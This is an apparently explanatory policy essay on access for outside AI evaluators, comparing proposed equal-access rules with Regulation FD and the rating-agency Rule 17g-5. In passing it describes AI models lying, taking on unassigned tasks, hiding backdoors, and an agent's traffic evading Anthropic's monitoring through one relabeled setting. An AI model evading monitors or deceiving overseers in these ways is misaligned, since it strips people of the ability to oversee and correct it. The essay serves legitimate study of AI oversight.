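# Guaranteed and equal model access for AI evaluators, compared with Regulation FD

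## What evaluators need from developers, and how the law could guarantee it

An outside evaluator is a person or organization that tests an AI model or examines the safety practices around it, but is not part of the developer, the company that trains and controls the model. Evaluators usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyze its responses. Some tests measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology. Others look for behavior nobody asked for, such as lying or taking on tasks the user never assigned. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again that ends when the developer decides whether to release the model.

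By one estimate that NPR quotes, the field has a few dozen organizations worldwide. Nonprofits do much of the work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies models that carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. Commercial firms have begun to join them, including the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic chose in September 2026. University researchers also test models, often without any arrangement with the developer. Governments run their own institutes, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits the British and American ones with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release.

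Developers test their own models and know them better than anyone, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons for outsiders to test them too. A company cannot foresee every risk in its own product, and it has a commercial interest in releasing quickly. Outside evaluations also help people who don't run tests themselves. A hospital or a bank that wants to buy an AI system can rely on a shared assessment instead of doing its own. Insurers need figures on risk before they can write a policy, and some now exclude harm from AI. Regulators need evidence that does not come from the company they regulate, and the models affect the public whether or not outsiders test them. Brundage and colleagues also point out that, without credible checks, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost.

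Outsiders can evaluate a model well only with things that the developer holds. Under selective access, the developer decides which evaluators get access and on what terms. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had the same access as any ordinary user, and a few had earlier or deeper access.

### The depths of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access into three parts: direct access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it.

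Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. A developer can make this access far more useful by supplying a version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary product declines to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether the model knows how, but testing the version without refusal training would show whether it does. Black-box testing cannot cover all possible inputs because there are far too many to sample. It will therefore miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behavior, unless a test includes the trigger.

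Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings. For example, evaluators may read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or word fragment, or may fine-tune the model by training it further on data they choose. If a model gives a certain harmful one-word answer once in ten thousand tries, an evaluator who samples a thousand answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000). An evaluator who can read the log-probabilities finds that answer's probability with a single query.

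People do not agree on what "grey-box access" means, though. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and tool records of a running system without any view of the model's internals, which is what a company has when it runs somebody else's model. A statute that guaranteed "grey-box access" without listing what it covers would have two possible meanings.

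White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. The evaluator can alter the activations as the model runs to see whether a capability that safety training had suppressed comes back. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such interventions exposed dangerous capabilities that testing through inputs and outputs had missed. Evaluators can do this work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

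Some risks lie outside the model. Developers now use AI agents inside their own companies, and their ability to notice an agent doing damage depends on monitoring software, permissions and staff habits. Evaluators learn about these from logs, internal documents and interviews, and get the fullest view in an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what METR found in three weeks of testing Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026. The system watched only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing one setting relabeled an agent's traffic and hid it from the monitoring. Questioning the model would not have revealed this. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists documentation, data,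 code, models and information about internal governance as things that evaluators may need.

Time limits what an evaluator can learn from this access. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organizations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five days to evaluate the model Astra, cut the scope of its work to fit, and then got four. In that time an evaluator can run existing tests, but can rarely design new ones or find out why a test failed and run it again.

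### The developer's leverage

Because the developer holds all of these things, it has power over the evaluators who need them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how readers interpret it.

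Developers' control over access can distort results because evaluators depend on that access for future work, and a developer can end it or decline to renew it without giving a reason. An evaluator therefore knows, without being threatened, that a harsh report puts its access at greater risk than a mild one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who depend on industry resources and feel pressure, even without censorship, to avoid findings that might lose them those resources. METR says that it takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations cordial. Payment increases the pressure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the term "evaluator capture" for the effect of depending on revenue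 from the companies under evaluation, and compares it with the position of credit-rating agencies before 2008, when the issuers of securities paid for their own ratings.

Letting developers choose their evaluators would skew the record even if every evaluator were incorruptible, because honest experts differ in their methods and in how they read doubtful evidence. If ten evaluators each had an independent one-in-five chance of missing a certain flaw, a developer that picked one at random would get a clean report 20% of the time. A developer that privately commissioned all ten and published the report it liked best would get a clean one about 89% of the time. Real developers do not go that far, but they can learn a good deal from evaluators' track records about who is likely to find what. In a similar case with the roles reversed, Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot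 Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement for auditors partly to stop companies from shopping for favorable ones.

The evidence is stronger for developers' power over evaluators, and for evaluators' incentive to please them, than for any effect on what evaluators report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. A new evaluator therefore has to earn its editorial freedom from the company it is judging. Neither the contract nor Anthropic's policy shows that an evaluator has softened a finding, and there are signs of the opposite. METR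 disclosed the hole in Anthropic's monitoring, and SecureBio published the embarrassing detail about its four days. A developer that wants a credible verdict also needs an evaluator known for candor.

Finance relied on the same restraint, which sometimes failed. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. AI evaluators have fewer potential clients than accounting firms ever did, so the worry is reasonable for them even without a proven case.

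### Four legal instruments

Proposals to change this arrangement use the word "access" to mean at least four different things. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical example, a university microbiologist who has no contract with the developer and wants to know whether a new model gives dangerous help with pathogens.

Her immediate problem is that the developer's filters may flag her questions as misuse, and the company may suspend her account or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith research from legal action, and a technical safe harbor protects it from suspension and blocking. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for such protection, modeled on what already exists for people who look for security flaws in software. Speakers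 at a workshop that Stanford, MIT and Princeton researchers helped to convene later that year repeated the call, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). A safe harbor would let the microbiologist test the public product without these threats, but it would not give her access to anything more.

A regulator with the power to demand access can order the developer to open its model, files or offices. Onsite examinations are ordinary in banking and nuclear power. The microbiologist benefits only if the regulator hires her or publishes what it learns. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit and keep enough specialists to do the work alone, and they would rather not concentrate oversight in a single institution. They want private auditors under public supervision.

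A minimum-access duty would give her a claim of her own. The developer would have to grant qualified evaluators a stated level of access, whether or not anyone else had it. "Qualified" here means that she meets published criteria of competence, independence and security, and that someone other than the developer has judged her against them. The hard part is stating the level. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that is in practice, which is the gap that Charnock and colleagues set out to fill in January 2026. Kalkar and colleagues would settle the matter by procedure, case by case:

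1. The evaluator writes a plan before testing that names the question, the version of the system and the evidence needed.
2. The body that designates evaluators checks that the request is proportionate.
3. The company may object and offer something else instead.
4. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration authority makes a final and binding decision.

An evaluator who still cannot get the material may report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company does not pass by withholding it. Kalkar and colleagues borrow parts of this approach from Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Article 40 requires researchers to show that the access they request is necessary and proportionate to their purpose, and lets companies propose alternative data.

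Under an equal-access rule, a developer must offer all qualified evaluators whatever access it gives one of them, on the same terms. If the developer has given METR access to its model's internals, the microbiologist can ask for the same, but if it has admitted nobody, it can refuse her too without breaking the rule. The rule targets favoritism and would remove much of the developer's leverage over evaluators, because the developer could no longer respond to a harsh report by shutting out its author while a gentler rival kept access.

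Under Regulation FD, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, a listed company that gives important unpublished information to analysts, or to investors likely to trade on it, must give the same information to the public. The rule invites comparison with access for AI evaluators because the SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) justified it partly by the fear that analysts would slant their reports to keep their access, and by accounts of companies shutting critical analysts out of calls and meetings.

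A duty to undergo an audit differs from all four instruments. Illinois enacted such a duty in July 2026. From 2028, large developers there must retain a competent and financially independent auditor every year, but they still choose the auditor.

### Equal and deep are different things

Giving evaluators equal access does not ensure that they have enough access to find serious problems. Suppose one developer gives twenty evaluators black-box access for five days each, while a competitor lets one favored firm study its model's internals for four months and turns everyone else away. The first developer treats its evaluators equally, but none of them is likely to find a well-hidden backdoor. The competitor may get a much better examination, though from a firm with a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Only the competitor would violate an equal-access rule, and it could comply by ending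 that firm's access.

Depth and equality of access therefore need separate measures. Depth describes a single arrangement, including the kind of contact with the model, the information provided and the number of days. Charnock and colleagues' January paper offers a scale for the contact and the information, from black-box access with minimal information, through grey-box access with substantial information, to white-box access with comprehensive information. Equality describes all of a developer's arrangements together, and measuring it requires comparing what qualified evaluators with similar questions received. Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish the terms on which an evaluator gets resources from whether those resources are adequate for the purpose. In one of their cases, a joint test of AI agents by government institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test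 data, but there is no record that it ran a model. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, a difference that a count of participants would miss.

The qualification about similar questions matters in practice because evaluators doing different work may need different access. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside assessors. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published in Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, objected that each had different terms. Apollo Research gets four months inside the company but may speak only with staff whom OpenAI selects. Transluce may see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, while Goodfire has been promised "deep access" to models and systems. Some of these differences may follow from the work, since Goodfire specializes in the inner workings of models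 and could do little without such access. Checking for favoritism would require comparing all four agreements, but the announcement describes METR's terms only as "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements."

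## Equal access in finance, 2000 to the 2010s: Regulation FD and the rating agency rule

In the 1990s, American investors faced similar favoritism from listed companies. Analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and advise clients on whether to buy or sell the shares. Many companies told favored analysts and large investment funds that earnings would beat or miss expectations before they told anyone else. Those who heard first could trade before the price moved, while other investors learned the reason only afterwards.

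Insider trading law did not clearly forbid selective disclosure. In Dirks (1983), the Supreme Court had held that an insider who passes on a secret is liable only if he gains personally. A finance director who briefs an analyst to avoid a shock on results day can plausibly deny any such gain. When the SEC adopted Regulation FD in August 2000, it argued that selective disclosure had essentially the same economic effects as insider trading, which the law punished severely.

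Nearly 6,000 people and organizations had written to the SEC about its proposal. Most were individual investors, and almost all of them wanted the rule. Securities firms and companies mostly agreed that selective disclosure was wrong but disputed the remedy. Some thought the evidence was anecdotal. Others asked the SEC to let voluntary practice develop, citing a February 2000 survey in which most responding companies had begun to open some conference calls to individual investors.

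The SEC replied that selective disclosure, like insider trading, happens out of public view and so could not be measured precisely. It relied on press reports, surveys in which company staff acknowledged the practice, and its own staff's experience. It also pointed out that all the press reports it cited dated from after it had begun to draw attention to the issue, so companies had continued the practice knowing that the regulator was watching. The SEC responded to the suggestion that it prosecute the worst cases under existing law by saying that critics had faulted it before for making new law through enforcement, and that writing a rule was the more careful course.

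### Whom the rule binds and which recipients trigger it

Regulation FD applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or that must file reports with it. It excludes foreign governments, most investment funds and "foreign private issuers", a category that includes many foreign companies listed on American exchanges. Within a company, it covers directors, executives, investor relations and public relations officers, and any other employee or agent who regularly talks to market professionals or shareholders. The rule still applies if an executive has a junior colleague make the disclosure. If an employee leaks a secret in breach of a duty to the company, the leak does not count as the company's disclosure.

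The SEC had first proposed to cover disclosure to anybody outside the company. Companies objected that this would interfere with ordinary dealings with customers, suppliers and regulators, and the SEC narrowed the rule to people likely to trade on the information or to advise others who trade. The current text, in eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, the government's online copy of the regulation, names these recipients:

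- brokers and dealers, which includes the analysts who work for them;
- investment advisers and large institutional investment managers;
- investment companies and hedge funds;
- shareholders, where the company could reasonably foresee that they would buy or sell on the basis of what they hear.

A company may therefore tell a journalist, a customer or a government agency something important without publishing it. It may also share such information with its lawyers, bankers and accountants, who owe it a duty of confidence. Registered securities offerings are mostly outside the rule because another statute governs disclosure in them.

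The broadest exception covers anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A fund manager who agrees may learn in March what the public will learn in May. If he trades on it, he risks prosecution for insider trading, because he would breach the duty his promise created. The SEC could accept this unequal access because it was concerned with people profiting from the information in the market. The same exception in a rule for AI evaluators would do little to prevent favoritism, since evaluators want access for testing and commonly sign confidentiality agreements to get it.

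The exception also applies to private fundraising. A listed company that sells securities to a few investors without registering the sale usually gives them unpublished information. Under Regulation FD, it must either publish the important parts or get the investors to agree to keep them secret.

### What counts as "material nonpublic" information

Only information that is both "material" and "nonpublic" triggers the duty. Information is nonpublic if the company has not distributed it in a way that makes it available to investors generally. It is material if a reasonable shareholder would quite likely consider it important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Regulation FD defines neither term and relies on the definitions that courts had already developed.

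Securities lawyers and companies complained that the materiality standard was too vague for an executive deciding during a phone call whether he may answer a question. Many wanted a fixed threshold or a complete list of covered topics. The SEC refused both, quoting the Supreme Court's view that a bright line is easier to follow than a standard that requires judgment, but will cover too much or too little when the answer depends on the facts. Instead it gave examples of subjects that companies should check carefully, including earnings, mergers, new products, the gain or loss of a contract, a change of auditor and bankruptcy. None of these is automatically material. A small new contract may be immaterial to a large manufacturer but material to a company with three customers.

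Earnings guidance worried the SEC most. Suppose that analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share, and one of them privately asks its finance director whether that figure looks right. The director probably breaks the rule whether he says that the figure is too high, too low or correct, because even confirming it tells the analyst something about the coming results that other investors can only guess. A clear hint counts as an answer, and so does information that the company has split into small facts to make each one look trivial.

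Regulation FD still lets analysts draw their own conclusions from minor details. A company can tell an analyst that it has added a night shift at one plant, a detail that an ordinary investor would ignore. If the analyst combines it with figures from suppliers and concludes that sales are about to rise, the company has not broken the rule, even though the conclusion is important. Lawyers and analysts call this assembling a "mosaic". The SEC wanted to protect it because, unlike selective disclosure, it rewards skill and effort rather than access. The distinction is sound in principle, but it lets companies favor the analysts they like, since a detail without value to the public may be very valuable to a specialist.

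### Publishing at once, publishing promptly, or telling nobody

How quickly a company must publish depends on what its spokesperson knew. Under eCFR's *Definitions*, a selective disclosure is intentional if the speaker knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information is both material and nonpublic. When a disclosure is intentional, the company must publish the information at the same time, so in practice it has to plan the public announcement before the private conversation.

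If the disclosure was unintentional, the company must publish the information promptly. It has to act as soon as it reasonably can once a senior official has found out about the disclosure and realizes, or recklessly fails to realize, that the information was material and unpublished. The final deadline is 24 hours after that point or the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later. For example, if a senior official realizes at 10 a.m. on a Tuesday that an executive revealed such information in a meeting, the company has until 10 a.m. on Wednesday at the latest. If the official realizes it on a Friday evening, the company has until trading opens on Monday.

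A company can publish by filing a form with the SEC or by any other method reasonably designed to reach the public broadly. The SEC suggested a sequence for planned announcements such as quarterly results:

1. The company issues a press release with the results.
2. It gives notice of a conference call, with the time and instructions for joining.
3. It holds the call and lets any investor listen by telephone or over the internet.

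Analysts can then ask detailed questions on the call, and the company can answer them without selective disclosure because everyone hears the answer. In 2000 the SEC did not think posting news on a company's website was enough by itself to make it public. It also warned that it would be suspicious of a company that normally announced earnings by press release and then claimed a last-minute webcast had made a private briefing public.

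Regulation FD does not oblige a company to answer an analyst's question. It requires publication only if the company tells one of the named recipients something material, either at the same time or afterwards. A finance director who used to brief five analysts can therefore comply by briefing everybody or nobody. Other securities laws require companies to file periodic reports and announce certain events, but Regulation FD does not add to the topics they must cover.

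Opponents expected many companies to choose silence. They argued that executives unsure what was material would stop talking informally to anyone, and that investors as a whole would know less. Others who wrote to the SEC replied that shareholders and analysts would not put up with silence. The SEC took the risk seriously enough to soften the rule, but still let companies stay silent.

### Enforcement by the SEC alone

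Most of the softening concerned liability. Investors cannot sue a company merely because it broke Regulation FD. According to the text in FindLaw's *No effect on antifraud liability*, failing to publish information that only Regulation FD required the company to publish does not violate Rule 10b-5, the SEC's securities fraud rule, on which private investors usually base their claims. An investor who sold too early because a fund had heard the news first has no claim on that ground alone, however large the loss. Investors can still bring the kinds of claims that existed before Regulation FD, for instance against an executive who sold a tip.

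That leaves enforcement to the SEC, which can order a company to stop, or ask a court for an injunction and a financial penalty, and can pursue an individual who caused the violation or helped with it. The SEC must show that the company's spokesperson knew the information was material and nonpublic, or was reckless about it. It can punish a mistaken judgment about materiality only if no reasonable person in the same circumstances would have made it, and it accepted that a careless phrase in answer to an unexpected question deserves more tolerance than the same phrase in a prepared statement. A company that violates the rule also does not lose its right to use simplified paperwork when it next raises money. Companies had thought that losing this right would be too harsh, and the SEC agreed that it would hurt shareholders and employees.

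These limits made the rule easier for companies to accept and give executives less reason to refuse every conversation, but they also make violations hard to detect. A regulator has to find out what people said in private when neither party has much reason to report it, and the investors who lost money often cannot know that the conversation happened.

### What happened to analysts and small companies

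The rule took effect on October 23, 2000. Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013), in *Regulation FD*, reviewed the first decade or so of research comparing the periods before and after it. A number of companies had responded by publishing more, and investors in the average company did not seem worse informed. For small and high-technology companies, however, the reviewers found that the total information available in the market had fallen, which is the chilling effect that opponents had predicted.

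Small companies also lost the attention of analysts. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, information, and the cost of capital*, found that the rule caused a significant shift in which companies analysts followed. Small companies ended up with a higher cost of capital, the return investors demand for their money. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*, the small companies in the study had an average market value of $71 million.

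A brokerage firm pays for research out of the business it brings in, and few clients trade the shares of a $71 million company. Private conversations with management had made it cheap to follow such a company. Once analysts could hear nothing that the public did not hear, their work cost more or produced less, and the firm had reason to move them to larger companies. Investors then knew less about the small company and demanded a higher return for the uncertainty. Gomes and colleagues concluded that other channels of information could not make up for the lost one. A small company could publish everything it had once told its analysts, but unread press releases could not replace an analyst who explained the company to clients.

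There is better evidence that the rule removed an advantage based on personal connections. In *Sell-Side School Ties*, Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010) compared analysts' stock recommendations for companies where they had a school tie to a senior officer with their recommendations for other companies. Before Regulation FD, the recommendations with a school tie earned 9.36% a year more than those without one. After the rule, the difference was close to zero.

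The researchers also ran the comparison in the United Kingdom, which had not changed its rules on selective disclosure, and there the premium stayed large throughout the period. This makes the study more convincing than a before-and-after comparison alone. If analysts with school ties had been better judges of the companies they knew, their advantage should have survived in America as it did in Britain. Its disappearance suggests that much of it had come from what old acquaintances told them. The exact size of the premium matters less, and it varied with the method. *Sell Side School Ties* (Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy, 2008), an earlier version of the study, put the premium before the rule at 8.16% a year, measured with an imaginary portfolio that bought the shares connected analysts recommended and bet against those that unconnected analysts recommended.

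This study measures how much analysts knew. The SEC had also hoped that analysts would write more honestly once companies could no longer punish them by cutting off private information, but the school-tie result is little evidence of whether they did. An analyst may lose an informational advantage and still fear being excluded from the next meeting for writing a harsh report. For AI evaluators, the effect on honesty matters more than the effect on knowledge.

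Private meetings between investors and managers continued after 2000. Bengtzen (2017) writes that selected investors spend billions of dollars on "corporate access", a service that arranges such meetings.

### What else changed between 2000 and 2002

Studies that compare the years before and after October 2000 have a serious weakness, because much else changed in American markets around the same time. Technology shares had begun to collapse in March 2000, and a recession followed in 2001. Enron went bankrupt at the end of that year. Also in 2001, the stock exchanges finished switching from prices in fractions of a dollar to prices in cents, which narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and reduced brokerage firms' trading income. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate reporting and auditing. That year the exchanges also adopted new rules on analysts'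 conflicts of interest, and regulators investigated whether investment banks had pressed their analysts to praise clients.

Any of these shocks could have results that look like effects of Regulation FD. Analysts' forecasts might become less accurate because a recession makes earnings harder to predict. Brokerage firms with falling revenue might stop covering small companies even without the rule, since those bring in the least business. Investors might demand a higher return from small companies because they had just lost money on hundreds of small technology firms. Researchers can compare small companies with large ones to remove shocks that hit every company equally, but this doesn't remove shocks that hit small companies harder, as most of these probably did.

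The British comparison accounts for the worldwide fall in technology shares, but not for events that happened only in the United States. It is also hard to see why a change to prices in cents would remove the advantage of analysts who had attended the same university as management without affecting other analysts. New scrutiny of analysts is a more plausible rival explanation, as it might have made both analysts and their old friends in management more careful. The school-tie finding therefore deserves more confidence than the finding on the cost of capital, but neither completely isolates the effect of the rule.

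### The rating agencies' exemption

When the SEC adopted Regulation FD, it exempted credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which publish grades of how likely borrowers are to repay. A company could give an agency confidential information if the agency used it only to develop a rating and made its ratings publicly available. The SEC explained that agencies often obtain such information in their work, that it knew of no incident of selective disclosure involving them, and that they exist to publish their conclusions.

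Stock analysts therefore lost their private information in October 2000, while rating agencies kept theirs. This gave researchers a natural experiment, because they could compare a group affected by the rule with a similar group that was exempt. Jorion, Liu and Shi (2005), in *Informational effects of regulation FD*, reasoned that ratings should now be more informative to investors, because the agencies had become one of the few remaining outlets for information that companies did not publish. They measured how stock prices moved when an agency changed a company's rating, and found that both upgrades and downgrades had a much greater effect after the rule than before it. The result for upgrades is notable because most earlier research had found that prices responded to downgrades but hardly at all to upgrades.

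The timing is still a problem because investors were frightened after Enron, and a downgrade may move the price more in a frightened market regardless of what the agency knows. That explanation fits upgrades less well. Together, the two results support the view that private access made ratings more informative, but the evidence would be stronger if the effect had weakened when the exemption ended.

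Congress provided that opportunity in 2010. Many people blamed the agencies for giving high grades to mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis, and section 939B of the Dodd-Frank Act, which reformed financial regulation after the crisis, required the SEC to remove their exemption. The SEC did so that October, and the exemption no longer appears in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations.

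The removal may not have changed anything in law. The agencies argued that Regulation FD had never listed them among the recipients that trigger its duties, and that the general exception for confidentiality agreements covered them anyway because their contracts with companies already required secrecy. Some securities lawyers agreed, while others wondered whether Congress would be satisfied if nothing changed in practice.

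Three accounting researchers, Ashiq Ali, Ningzhong Li and Hoyoun Kyung, tested the agencies' claim and described the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank’s Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). They expected the legal doubt to make managers more selective in what they told the agencies. Managers would still share good news, but they had a new excuse to withhold bad news and hope that the next quarter would be better. Agencies would then not learn the bad news until the company published it. The researchers therefore checked whether agencies became more likely to downgrade a company in the five days after it announced its earnings. Between 2006 and 2014 they did, and the result held when the researchers used ten or thirty days instead, or looked at separate earnings forecasts by management.

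They concluded that the agencies had lost access to some negative information, that downgrades had become less timely, and that the old exemption had been useful. The first conclusion is an inference, because the researchers had the dates of downgrades but no record of the agencies' conversations with companies. Dodd-Frank also made agencies more liable for inaccurate ratings, so an agency that already knew the bad news might have feared a lawsuit and waited for the company to confirm it publicly. The longer windows do not settle which explanation is right, because they include the first five days.

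Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* that after the law passed, agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings, and their downgrades gave investors less information. They attribute this to agencies protecting their reputations. Losing private information would also be expected to make downgrades less informative, but so would downgrading companies to be on the safe side. The effects of creating the exemption and of removing it both suggest that confidential access had a real benefit, but other changes in the same years could explain part of each effect.

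### Rule 17g-5 and the unsolicited rating

The exemption let companies talk to rating agencies, but it did not help an agency that nobody had hired. This became a serious problem in structured finance, where banks pool mortgages or other loans and sell securities that pay out from the pool. The bank arranging a deal chooses and pays the rating agency, and it gives the detailed loan data needed for a rating only to the agencies it is considering. It can therefore ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The others cannot publish a competing opinion because they lack the data.

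In December 2009 the SEC amended its Rule 17g-5 to open up the data. The amendment applies to agencies registered with the SEC and took effect in June 2010. It works as follows:

1. An agency that has accepted an assignment to rate a structured finance deal lists the deal on a password-protected website, with the address of a second site that the arranger of the deal maintains.
2. The arranger promises the hired agency in writing to post on that second site all the information it gives the agency for the rating, at the same time as it gives it. The promise extends to information for monitoring the rating later.
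3. Any other registered agency may enter both sites without charge, once it has filed a certification with the SEC.
4. In the certification, the agency undertakes to use the information only to produce or monitor ratings and to keep it confidential. If it looks at ten or more deals in a year, it must also rate at least a tenth of them.

An agency that opened the files of fifty deals would thus have to rate five of them, while an agency that opened the files of nine would not have to rate any. The requirement was meant to keep agencies from browsing competitors' deals for commercial intelligence.

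Rule 17g-5 is closer than Regulation FD to an equal-access rule for AI evaluators. Regulation FD makes a company choose between telling the market and telling nobody. Under Rule 17g-5, the arranger keeps the loan data from the public but cannot choose which registered agencies may see them. The qualified professionals who receive the data must keep them secret and show that they use them for the purpose the rule serves. In practice, the arranger has to share the data, because otherwise no agency could rate the deal, and many investors buy only rated securities.

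Few unsolicited ratings followed, because the rule gave rival agencies information but no income. An agency needs analysts to model thousands of loans and a committee to approve the grade, and the arranger pays only the agency it hired. Investors might value a second opinion, but the agency cannot easily charge them for a grade it publishes to everyone. The duty to rate a tenth of the deals adds to the expense, since an agency that looks at many deals must then rate some without pay. Rival agencies also have little time, because an opinion is most useful before investors buy, and an outside agency starts later than the one that has been talking to the arranger.

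An agency that wants to be hired next time also has a reason to keep quiet. A harsh grade on a bank's deal may please investors, but the bank decides who rates its next one. Rule 17g-5 stopped the bank from withholding data from its critics, but the bank could still refuse to hire them. A small agency with few arrangers as clients has less to lose from giving a harsh grade, but is also least able to pay for the work.

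## Access by invitation, 2023 to mid-2026

The SEC wrote its rules on access after companies and analysts had dealt with each other in private for decades. Outside testing of AI models is much newer, and it also began without any rule about which testers a developer had to give access to. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it invited a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. The team, which later became METR, could not fine-tune the model and did not get the final version before release.

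### The pledges of 2023 and the government institutes

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts. They did not promise any particular depth or length of testing, and they kept control over who the experts were and what they could publish. A company could have claimed to meet the commitment by hiring one friendly consultant for two days. More companies made commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Charnock and colleagues note that these also included external evaluations.

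Governments also set up their own testers. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute could order a developer to hand over a model. They were still in a stronger position than a nonprofit, because a developer that dislikes one nonprofit can invite another but has no substitute for a national government.

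The institutes choose what to look for. UK AISI's priorities, listed in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, include help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on people's beliefs and mental health, and models that act on their own. The developer still decides which version of the model the institute receives and when. According to NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a new brief. It now writes guidelines on the security of AI systems and helps industry develop voluntary standards.

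Governments have published little about their tests. Brundage and colleagues single out the British institute for sharing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings, though they still call the amount limited.

### What invited evaluators received

Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing as it stood at the end of 2025. The deepest tests they knew of were by CAISI, UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models. These evaluators queried models through an API, the interface software uses to send requests. They had some access to versions without refusal training and could read some of the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They also saw a few unpublished documents and interviewed one staff member. On some points they had only the company's private assurance. As far as Brundage and colleagues knew,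 none of these tests included access to the model's internals.

Even evaluators with access to the chain of thought sometimes received a fixed set of examples instead of the reasoning behind each answer. Companies also often declined to promise not to train on an evaluator's questions. A model trained on a test may score higher on it next time without being any safer, so the evaluator may have to write a new one.

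Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days, while certification in aviation takes months. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is at most a quarter of the 20 business days that an independent evaluation often needs, according to AEF-1. SecureBio later had four days with Astra. Developers have a practical reason to keep evaluations short, since long ones take up staff time and may delay a release.

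Evaluators also lose some of their access time. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers sometimes update a model during the evaluation, which invalidates the results so far, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded. Some API faults appear only after a test has run for hours. An evaluator with a month can repeat the test, but one with four days may have to drop it.

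Access has improved somewhat. Charnock and colleagues mention longer windows and access to the chain of thought in recent evaluations. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version of a report on whether its models might sabotage its work, so that METR could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. OpenAI privately told METR what it expected of future models, and METR used this information in its analysis of GPT-5.1 Codex-Max. These examples all concern an evaluator that developers already knew. Developers have good reason to trust a tester that has kept their secrets before, but a newcomer cannot build such a record without first being invited.

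Developers also differ in how open they are to outside evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic have lasting relationships with them, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, presents outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a supplement to the work of internal teams, to be used "where appropriate". Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides when outside assessment is appropriate.

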